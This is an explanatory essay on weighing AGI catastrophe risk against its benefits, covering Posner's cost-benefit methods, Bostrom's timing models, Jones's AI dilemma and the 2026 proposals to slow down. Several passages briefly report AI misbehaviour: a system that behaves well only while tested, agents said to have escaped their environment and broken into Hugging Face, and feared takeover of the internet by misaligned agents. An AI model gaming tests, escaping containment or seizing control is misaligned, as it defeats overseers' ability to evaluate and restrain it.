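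## How can a possible catastrophe be weighed against a large possible gain?

A health ministry can compare the illness a new vaccine should prevent with the side effects seen in trials, but nobody can test AGI on a small group first. The same systems would produce both the gains and the dangers, so a government can't choose only the gains. Several writers have still tried to compare the two, and their methods differ mainly in how much one has to know to use them.

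### Does the risk deserve any attention?

Sotala and Yampolskiy start with a modest question, whether it is reasonable to ignore AGI risk completely. They argue that this requires a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

- AGI is very remote.
- AGI would pose no major risk even if it arrived.
- People can do very little effective work on the problem yet.
- It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

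They answer the claim that AGI is remote by pointing to the disagreement among experts. If expertise in AI doesn't produce reliable predictions, nobody is entitled to be sure that AGI is near or that it is far off. They also dispute the claim that it is too early to do anything, because research might show that whole classes of AGI design are unsafe, and developers would benefit from knowing this before investing heavily in those designs.

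The argument works even for someone who doubts every step. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving this century, thinks it would then have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and gives early research a 20 percent chance of preventing that catastrophe. Early research then has a 0.4 percent chance of averting a disaster. That is four times the risk of 0.1 percent a century used in the asteroid comparison, and in many models the asteroid risk is a fifth of that figure or less.

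The four propositions leave out cost, although Sotala and Yampolskiy accept earlier in the same survey that inaction could be reasonable if the proposed remedies cost too much. The omission matters far more for a ban or a long delay than for a few research posts, because stopping or delaying AGI would also give up whatever good it might do. The propositions therefore support a research budget but can't settle whether to stop or slow development. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the judge Richard Posner wanted even less than a research programme, because he thought dedicated efforts on AGI could wait while people gathered more information.

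### Putting a price on catastrophe

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst multiplies the harm a disaster would do by its probability and compares the result with the cost of prevention. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applies this method to tsunamis and says analysts should compare annual costs with annual expected losses, not with the total loss from one disaster. If a tsunami does $100 billion of damage once a century, protection is worth at most $1 billion a year. He concludes that better warnings and emergency systems would probably have been worth their cost before the Indian Ocean tsunami, but that moving people away from most coasts would not.

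Tsunamis have happened often enough that their frequency can be estimated. For disasters with no such record, Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* uses a method he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis, which Parson explains in his review of the book. The method divides what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. If the real probability seems much higher, society should probably spend more.

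Posner illustrates this with a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans, according to the magazine Reason. At $7 million a life, plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, the loss comes to $1 quadrillion. The American government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That amount would make sense if the probability of an attack were two in a million a year. An analyst can suspect that the true probability is higher without knowing what it is. Parson guessed that it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

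Analysts can apply the same calculation to AGI, although Posner did not. If the world spent $1 billion a year on preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people, and each life counted for $2 million, the spending would imply an annual probability of one in 16 million. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 should want to spend more, unless extra spending would barely reduce it.

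That last condition is serious. Parson points out that Posner compares total spending with total risk, when the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar achieves. Suppose that spending *E* reduces the probability *P* of a loss *L* according to *P* = *kE*^(−*a*), where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how well spending works. The best level of spending satisfies *E*/*L* = *aP*. Posner's ratio equals the probability only if *a* is 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the spending cuts the risk by only about 7 percent, and the best ratio of spending to loss is a tenth of the probability. Posner accepts that he does not assess particular remedies and uses the method only for rough comparisons. Analysts can at least estimate what a new telescope would find when the risk is from asteroids, but nobody knows *a* for research on AGI safety.

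### Very small and invented probabilities

Posner also proposed cutting the value of a life about a hundredfold when the annual chance of death is below one in a million. The Harvard Crimson quotes his view that people have such difficulty grasping minuscule probabilities that they would ignore the risk and "demand zero compensation for bearing it." But people's failure to grasp a risk is a poor reason for their government to ignore it. Parson adds that people tend to overestimate small risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded.

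On Posner's figures, the rule also leads to the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as killing everyone. He valued the loss from human extinction by a 10-kilometre asteroid at $600 trillion. This counts six billion deaths, doubled to allow for lost future lives, at $50,000 each. A two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people, but the annual chance of a strike, about one in 250,000, is too high for the reduced value of life to apply. He therefore used $2 million a life, which gives a loss of $3 quadrillion.

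Parson still finds the case for spending more on asteroids persuasive, because a normal value of life would only strengthen it. The discount for tiny risks would seldom matter for AGI, because few people who worry about AGI think its risk is anywhere near as small as one in a million. But they don't know the probability, and the inverse method only helps when the implied figure is obviously too high or too low.

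Posner's closest parallel to AGI is a particle collider. When Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new collider in 2000, some people feared it might produce a strange form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. As with AGI, the benefit and the risk came from the same research, and the only evident way to reduce the risk was to restrict that research. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting the risk. He then assumed a one in ten million annual chance of human extinction, valued the expected loss over ten years at $500 million, and concluded that the collider was not worth building.

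Parson shows how easily the answer changes with the numbers chosen. If the risk is one in 500 million a year, an upper bound from the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. With the lowest of the Brookhaven estimates, the expected loss falls to $10,000. A conventional value of life would multiply Posner's $500 million by 40 to 100, to as much as $50 billion. Posner later suggests that the benefits might be zero. Someone who wants a particular answer can find respectable numbers to support it, and estimates for AGI leave at least as much room for this.

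Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, accuses Posner of abandoning his own method in an online discussion of terrorism, where he treated a deeply uncertain danger as unsuited to calculations of probability. But a government that refuses to calculate must still decide how much to spend on prevention, even if it decides to spend nothing. American procedure makes this decision easy to overlook. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) explains that the White House office that reviews regulations does not examine how agencies set their agendas, so nobody applies cost-benefit analysis to the choice not to act. An agency could therefore ignore AGI without having to justify the risk, although it would have to justify the cost of any strict rules it proposed.

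A society can also afford to prevent only so many catastrophes. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down when applied to each catastrophe in isolation. Suppose that ten disasters threaten a country and that preventing each would be worth 15 percent of its income. Each programme looks justified on its own, but paying that much for all ten would take one and a half times the country's income. AGI safety therefore has to compete for money with the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war, even if all three pass a cost-benefit test separately.

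### When the future outweighs everything else

Posner doubled the death toll to allow for people who would never be born. On the impersonal view, the loss is far larger, because it includes everyone who might have lived if humanity had settled space. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* therefore puts safety far ahead of speed.

Suppose a civilisation could use the galaxies for a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total value. Extinction would lose all of it, so reducing the probability of extinction by one percentage point also saves about 1 percent. Bostrom therefore writes that a one-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, delaying AGI by ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by only one in 100 million.

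This explains why small changes in risk matter so much to people who accept the impersonal view, but it does not show that any particular delay would reduce the risk. A delay might increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and the same enormous stakes would then be a reason not to wait.

The ten-million-year figure also depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. If people discount future well-being by 1 percent a year, a one-year delay loses about 1 percent of its total value, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies waiting only a year. A constant risk of extinction after AGI has the same effect, because it leaves humanity with less expected future to lose. The table shows roughly how the answer changes for someone who otherwise expects humanity to survive the arrival of AGI.

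| Yearly discount rate, or yearly risk of extinction afterwards | Delay worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| None, for a billion years | 10 million years |
| 0.001% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1 year |

Bostrom says that his conclusion can hold under some discounting, and many utilitarians reject any discounting of well-being, because pain is just as bad if it happens later. Continuing extinction risk is a harder problem because it is a matter of fact, not ethics. Defending Bostrom's figure requires believing that humanity will eventually become very safe, perhaps because no single disaster could reach all the worlds it had settled.

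The person-affecting view gives a different answer because it judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those alive now, so the empty galaxies are not a loss to anyone. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That is a terrible loss, but he considered it broadly comparable with poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. The exception is the chance that people alive now will live long enough to benefit from life-extending technology. Anyone who takes that chance seriously has a reason to want speed as well as safety. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 model.

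Many people distrust any argument in which one consideration outweighs all others. Practical Ethics, a blog from Oxford, observes that if human survival is so valuable, it would tend to overshadow concern for individual people. A government that fully accepted the argument might sacrifice millions of lives for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, even if its estimate of that reduction were largely a guess.

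Economists have met the same problem in climate policy. Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of an unlimited loss could dominate a cost-benefit calculation. Econlib (2016), an economics website, reports that the economist William Nordhaus replied that this reasoning would have society spend $10 trillion to avert a one in 100 billion risk from an asteroid. Spending that much would imply that avoiding the impact is worth 10^24 dollars, around ten billion times the world's annual output. Econlib also endorses a challenge from the writer Ronald Bailey, who asked why nobody had applied the same analysis to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilisation. Extreme measures against AGI would need the same analysis, since a government powerful enough to stop everyone from building it might become a permanent tyranny.

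*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* avoids the problem by keeping astronomical numbers out of most government decisions. It argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies more spending on catastrophic risks for the sake of people alive now. Governments would do more for the distant future only if present people were willing to pay for it. This is a sensible rule for a democracy because voters can accept it without having thought about other galaxies. But it makes most of what Bostrom cares about depend on the present generation's generosity.

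### How much risk is wealth worth?

Posner argued that people in rich countries gain little happiness from additional wealth, so higher consumption is unlikely to make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. Parson complained that this argument was too vague to use. The economist Charles Jones makes the comparison exact in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by calculating how large a one-off chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the economic growth that AI might bring.

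His answer depends on the utility function, a formula for how well off a person is at each level of consumption. He uses

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

where *c* is yearly consumption, measured so that the American average of about $40,000 equals 1. The number *γ* (gamma) measures curvature, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than that. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because Americans' choices about small risks put the value of a year of life at around $250,000.

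With *γ* at 2, *ū* has to be 7, and utility is 7 − 1/*c*. A person with average consumption has a utility of 6. Ten times the consumption raises it only to 6.9, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. With logarithmic utility, ten times the consumption gives 8.3, and there is no upper limit. People with these two utility functions would value small risks to their lives equally today but would accept very different levels of risk from AGI.

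In Jones's model, society decides once whether to use the AI. If it does, everyone dies immediately with probability *δ*, and otherwise people enjoy faster growth. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Future utility also counts for 1 percent less each year, after an allowance for births. Adding up all future utility with *γ* at 2 gives

*U* = 7 / (0.01 + *m*) − 1 / (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

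for each person now alive, where *m* is the death rate and *g* is the growth rate. Without AI, *U* is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, *U* is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. Society should use the AI only if (1 − *δ*) × 341.7 is greater than 325, which means that *δ* must be below 4.9 percent.

Suppose that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. *U* then rises to about 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 percent. Most of that comes from longer lives, since the acceptable risk would still be 26 percent with no additional growth. Longer life is worth so much more than growth because extra years do not have diminishing returns, whereas a rich person gains little from another house.

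Jones's results for other values of *γ* follow the same pattern. "Unlimited wealth" here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite, the best possible economic outcome.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 1 or less, the formula implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a reason to doubt the formula at low values of *γ*, at least for outcomes so far from ordinary experience.

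A government can use these calculations to work out how much risk would be acceptable, but not how much there is. In a simpler version of the model, Jones tries annual extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent, figures he calls "completely made up". With logarithmic utility and 10 percent growth, the best choice at a 1 percent annual risk is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At 2 percent, it is best not to start. A difference of one percentage point reverses the recommendation, and estimates of AI risk are nowhere near that precise.

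### What the model leaves out

People who cared only about those now alive, and who discounted the future at 1 percent a year, would also arrive at the 4.9 and 29 percent figures. Giving the future more and more weight lowers the risk worth taking for wealth alone toward zero, as Bostrom would expect.

If AI also lengthens lives, however, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk, to above 90 percent in one of Jones's cases. In a simpler example, he assumes that the same number of people are born each year. If each of them lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, so a utilitarian who values the distant future as much as the present would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange.

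Jones and Bostrom reach such different conclusions mainly because they compare different things. Jones compares using the AI with never using it and never getting its medicines any other way. Bostrom compares getting the technology early with getting it late, and on his timescale a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing. If people could have the same medicines 50 years later at much less risk, waiting would be better from an impersonal point of view. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work in *'The AI Dilemma'* by adding decisions about pausing. A coding error affected the original results, and the corrected results from August 2025 show that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

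The model also treats a certain loss of 10 percent of the population as exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance of losing everyone. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. But survivors of the first could rebuild and have children, while the second might end human history. Jones notes that people who care about this difference would accept less risk.

The acceptable risk also depends on income. With *γ* at 2, the formula gives about 10 percent for someone who consumes $20,000 a year, 4.9 percent for someone who consumes $40,000, and 2.4 percent for someone who consumes $80,000. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, provided they receive some of it. No single level of risk would therefore suit everyone, and a government that uses the average takes more risk than some citizens want and less than others would accept.

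### Advice for people with different values

Bostrom and colleagues look for recommendations that don't require settling such disagreements first. Their "vector field" approach is named after a mathematical map with an arrow at every point. Each point stands for a set of values or a political position, and the arrow shows how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policy a person in that position prefers. In their notation, someone who now gives economic equality an importance of *X* should give it an importance of *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) under special circumstances *Y*. A socialist and a conservative start with different values of *X*, but both may have reason to move in the same direction.

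The method helps only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had different implications for every ideology, *f* would be just a long list of separate cases. Bostrom and colleagues think there are patterns, and group them under four headings.

| Heading | What would be unusual | Where policy should move |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Very large gains, a real chance of destruction, and rapid change | Towards timely progress, more safety work, less upheaval, and drastic measures to stabilise the world if nothing else would prevent catastrophe |
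| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, and nobody knows who will end up with the wealth and power | Towards a share for everyone, a little support for many different values, and no unnecessary shifts in wealth and power |
| Population | Digital minds might suffer, and anyone could copy them cheaply | Towards protecting such minds and planning how many to create |
| Process | Events may be fast, technical and unlike anything before | Towards wiser and better-informed decisions, faster action, and rules that can adapt |

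Familiar principles might fail under the population heading. If digital minds could vote, those supporting a candidate could win an election by copying themselves. A country would have to deny some persons the vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let people with more computers buy more political influence. Liberals and conservatives might choose differently, but both would have reason to choose before digital minds first vote.

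### Compensation without consent

Bostrom and colleagues also consider people who would face the risk without a say in it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would face the same danger as its developers. They recommend that policymakers consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, which they call the Risk Compensation Principle. The compensation is for the chance of harm, because a girl who has died cannot collect damages and the developer may be unable to afford them.

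At Posner's value of $2 million a life, compensating people in advance for a 1 percent risk of death would cost $20,000 each, or $160 trillion for eight billion people. That is about twice the world's output in 2017. No company could pay that before building AGI, so in practice people would have to receive a share of the benefits afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues add that making innovators pay for every risk they create, without rewarding them for the benefits others receive, could discourage useful experiments. This objection is weaker for AGI than for most inventions, because failed experiments with other inventions would not normally endanger everyone.

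Compensating the girl would not show that she had consented to the gamble, since she might prefer her present life to a 99 percent chance of a richer one. Asking everyone would be difficult even in principle. If consent had to be unanimous, a single refusal could block the project, while a majority vote would still impose the risk on those who opposed it. Refusing the project would also affect people who hoped that AI would cure them. Parson similarly argues that people judge collider research by deep and conflicting commitments, but the scale of the research makes the choice inevitably collective.

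Advanced AI could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" able to talk almost anyone into almost any agreement. If a company used one to campaign for its AGI project, a vote in favour would be poor evidence that people had knowingly accepted the risk. They suggest that an agreement might count only if the person had access to a qualified AI adviser, but voters would still have to trust whoever supplied the adviser.

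### The argument from diminishing returns

Jones's acceptable risks are so low because of diminishing returns, which Bostrom and colleagues also use to argue for sharing wealth. Some goals, such as the guaranteed income in their example, are cheap to satisfy once an economy is large enough. They write that if a very rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its output, it would matter enormously whether it gave 0.1 percent or nothing, and much less whether it gave 1 percent or 10. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. On this reasoning, policy should focus more on preventing a future with no generosity than on making the future as generous as possible.

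The same reasoning supports making agreements early, while nobody knows who will win. Most people would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. So before AGI arrives, countries and companies could all expect to gain from a promise that the winner will share some of the proceeds and respect the losers' basic rights. The argument no longer works once one of them becomes confident of winning.

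It also applies only to values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes, such as a poor family's need for food and medicine. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible could always use another galaxy's resources, and two religious groups that claim the same holy site can't both have it, however rich they become. Jones's results also suggest that people may still compete fiercely for whatever keeps them alive if they value a longer life without diminishing returns.

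### Can the vector field settle a choice?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their criteria are abstract and would need further work to become concrete proposals. The vagueness is most obvious when the criteria conflict. Suppose a government is considering a two-year halt to the development of more powerful AI. The halt might improve safety by giving researchers more time, but it would delay progress. It might also reduce upheaval by slowing the pace of change, unless it caused a conflict with another country. Bostrom and colleagues provide no weights for combining these considerations, and they say that the importance of getting the benefits soon depends on the decision-maker's values.

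The method therefore contributes little to the argument between people who care mainly about the living and people who care mainly about future generations. It is more useful for criticising a plan that neglects something nearly everyone should care about. For example, a company's proposal to build superintelligence quickly, share none of the profits and ignore the welfare of digital minds would do badly on several criteria, whichever moral theory one started with.

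The desire for stability creates a more dangerous conflict, because the powers needed to prevent a catastrophe could also help someone dominate everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues would therefore want intensive surveillance or a singleton (a world order with one decision-making agency at the top) only if catastrophe were otherwise unavoidable. Somebody would have to decide whether that condition had been met, probably with no better estimate of the probability than Posner or Jones had. An actor strong enough to impose these measures would have an interest in deciding that the condition had been met.

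## Is it better for AGI to come sooner or later?

Nearly everyone at the Foresight workshop worried about catastrophe, but Duettmann reports that the dates they recommended for AGI ranged from "never" to "as soon as possible". People with the same values can give either answer because they disagree about whether the world will become safer or more dangerous before AGI arrives.

### Reasons for haste

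The longer people delay AGI, the larger the hardware overhang may be when it arrives, and the more likely a hard takeoff becomes. This argument assumes that chip production continues while software development is delayed. For example, a ban on training large models could create a large surplus of chips if factories kept making them.

Delay also gives more organisations time to catch up. In 2017 only a few had a realistic chance of building AGI, and a leader with few rivals could slow down near the end of development to concentrate on safety. But Duettmann also records the worry that other countries might threaten a leader who was about to pull far ahead, which could raise the risk of nuclear war.

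Another argument for haste depends on the difference between state risk and transition risk. A state risk grows the longer the world stays in a dangerous condition, like the risk of living beside a volcano. A transition risk comes only once, like the risk of crossing a river to get away from the volcano. On this view, the world is in danger for as long as anyone who builds an AGI is free to deploy it. A careful developer might end the danger by quickly deploying a "minimum viable" system, just capable enough to prevent a hostile takeover, and refining it afterwards.

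Suppose deploying this system today carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and safety research halves that risk every five years. The table shows the total risk, including the state risk that builds up before deployment.

| Years of waiting | State risk of 0.2% a year | State risk of 1% a year | State risk of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 11.8% | 28.1% |
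| 20 | 4.5% | 18.7% | 46.0% |

Someone who puts the state risk at 0.2 percent a year should wait at least a decade, and someone who puts it at 3 percent should deploy immediately, even if they agree about everything else. Nobody has a good way to measure this risk.

The example also assumes that the system would end the danger. To do that, it would have to stop every other dangerous project, which would give its owner the kind of power that many people fear from AGI. If it failed to stop them, the world would have taken the transition risk without ending the state risk.

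### Reasons for delay

Safety research needs time, and nobody knows how much. The workshop participants thought it might require solving hard problems in ethics, computer security and political coordination as well as in alignment. Some also believed that researchers could do much of the technical work only when AGI was close, because that work depends on how the system is built. If so, one extra year just before AGI arrives would help more than ten extra years early on.

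Drexler's AI services offered another reason to wait. If separate services can already do most of what people want, AGI adds less, and people could use them to help manage AGI when it arrives. The most extreme proposal at the workshop was to provide narrow AI good enough that society never built AGI. Duettmann warns that the developers closest to AGI would make the decision and might see narrow AI as "the eternal second-best option". They have since chosen general models, much as she feared.

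### Giving up AGI, or changing what comes first

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous research and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology posed dangers that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

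The precedents for an agreement to delay AGI are not very encouraging. Countries could give up biological weapons without giving up biology, but the research that leads to AGI also produces useful commercial software, so it would be harder to give up. Even with biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

Kurzweil supported a partial version, in which people would give up only the dangerous applications and also develop defences. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he doubted that this would be enough for AGI and put more hope in encouraging good values in society, which AGIs might then reflect. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that some AGIs might never adopt such values, whatever society they were in.

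Recent calls for a ban usually leave room for AGI later. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Under the letter's terms, the ban could end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed a global ban in a 2025 book, also seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. These are in effect proposals for a late date, although a ban with no fixed end could become permanent.

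Differential technological development, which Bostrom named in 2002, aims to change the order of inventions instead of the overall pace. It speeds up protective technologies and slows down dangerous ones so that, for example, a vaccine is ready before someone engineers the virus. McGinnis's plan to fund friendly AI follows the same logic.

Nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up. In one method of training AI systems, people compare a model's answers, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. Researchers developed this method partly to help with alignment, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, and the chatbots' success intensified the race. Research into how models work internally could have the same effect, because someone who understands a model may also see how to make it more powerful. Computer security is a safer choice, since it protects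 people without doing much to improve AI.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In a 2003 paper, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that people should often accept a high risk of extinction to get superintelligence soon. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the second takes the person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom therefore compares AGI to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

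In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He also assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

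If *p* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 as long as

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400

or about 97 percent. Even at a 90 percent risk of extinction, the expected remaining lifespan would be 140 years. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

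A better model allows people to wait while safety improves. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more deaths from AI than it allows from other causes. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the present death rate (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* measures how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and people should launch at a risk of 19 percent. After that, another year would reduce the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people would die before the launch.

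The table gives the best delay for different starting risks, according to the same formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
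| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

An early launch can be the better choice when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is slow, waiting achieves little. The hardest result to accept is that, under the model, this holds even for a 50 percent risk of killing everyone that falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting another year would barely reduce the risk.

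### How discounting and diminishing returns change the answer

The 97 percent limit also depends on valuing a year of life 1,000 years from now as much as next year. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 years and 40 expected years worth about 18. In the simplest model, this lowers the limit from 97 percent to 44 percent. In the timing model, people who face a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year should then wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. Bostrom stresses, however, that discounting rarely produces very long delays.

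If life after AGI would also be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life became twice as good, the limit would rise from 44 percent to 72 percent.

Diminishing utility makes people more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, taken from research in health economics, which makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year life instead of 35 times. In the simplest model without discounting, this lowers the highest acceptable risk only to 93 percent. Jones found an acceptable risk of 29 percent even when AI lengthened lives, partly because he assumed that it would double lifespans rather than multiply them by 35.

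The best date also depends on age and health, so a single average date for the whole world hides a conflict between people. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

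### Why Bostrom wants speed first and a pause later

Bostrom expects safety research to become much more productive once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could test the real system instead of guessing what it might be like, and could use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. It can also be worth hurrying to reach that stage, and he sums up this combination as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, the best launch date is after 1.3 years.

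He would not fix the length of the pause in advance, because tests might show how dangerous the system was. In his model, the risk could be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. A single test would change the expected risk to about 20 percent if the system passed and about 80 percent if it failed. The model is optimistic about tests, because a dangerous system that recognised them and behaved well only during them would pass every time.

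Medical progress could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom imagines a case in which ageing treatments developed without AGI cut the rate of decline by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then cause roughly as many deaths as 9.5 years at today's death rate, because the rate would be a tenth of today's for the last 45 years. But if systems close to AGI made war or biological attacks more likely, each year of waiting would be more dangerous and the pause should be shorter.

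Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose when AGI arrives. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research into secret military projects, or let hardware accumulate. It might also never end if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause, since that pause would end when a competitor caught up. He admits that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which doesn't leave much time.

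### Objections to Bostrom's model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper never mentions consent. He wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. A surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds, and building superintelligence would be like operating on everybody at once. The omission of consent is surprising, given the concern Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had shown for the girl in Azerbaijan.

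Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He thinks most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may well be right, although people with a fatal illness might answer differently. Many people also care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing after them. Bostrom considers affection between living relatives and finds that it roughly cancels out, because young people also want their parents to live, but this leaves out everyone not yet born.

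Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. If a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, people who care only about the living would launch AGI after nine years, when the risk is 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6 percent.

Bostrom says he is studying only one moral view, which is normal in philosophy. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom distance himself from advice that policymakers may still take literally. The complaint has some merit, because readers will remember a slogan about harbours more easily than the assumptions behind it.

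The model has a stranger consequence that does not depend on future generations. Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the share of the population that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the average cannot be all that matters, even to people who care only about the living.

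Another weakness of Bostrom's argument is that it assumes most of the danger comes at a single launch. He admits that deployment may be gradual, but thinks his reasoning still applies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in. If a system can cause serious harm during testing, the pause he recommends may begin too late.

### The proposals of 2026 to slow down

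On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, which made it easier to sign, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that the tools to do so would be useful.

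By September some of the signatories wanted to use them. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

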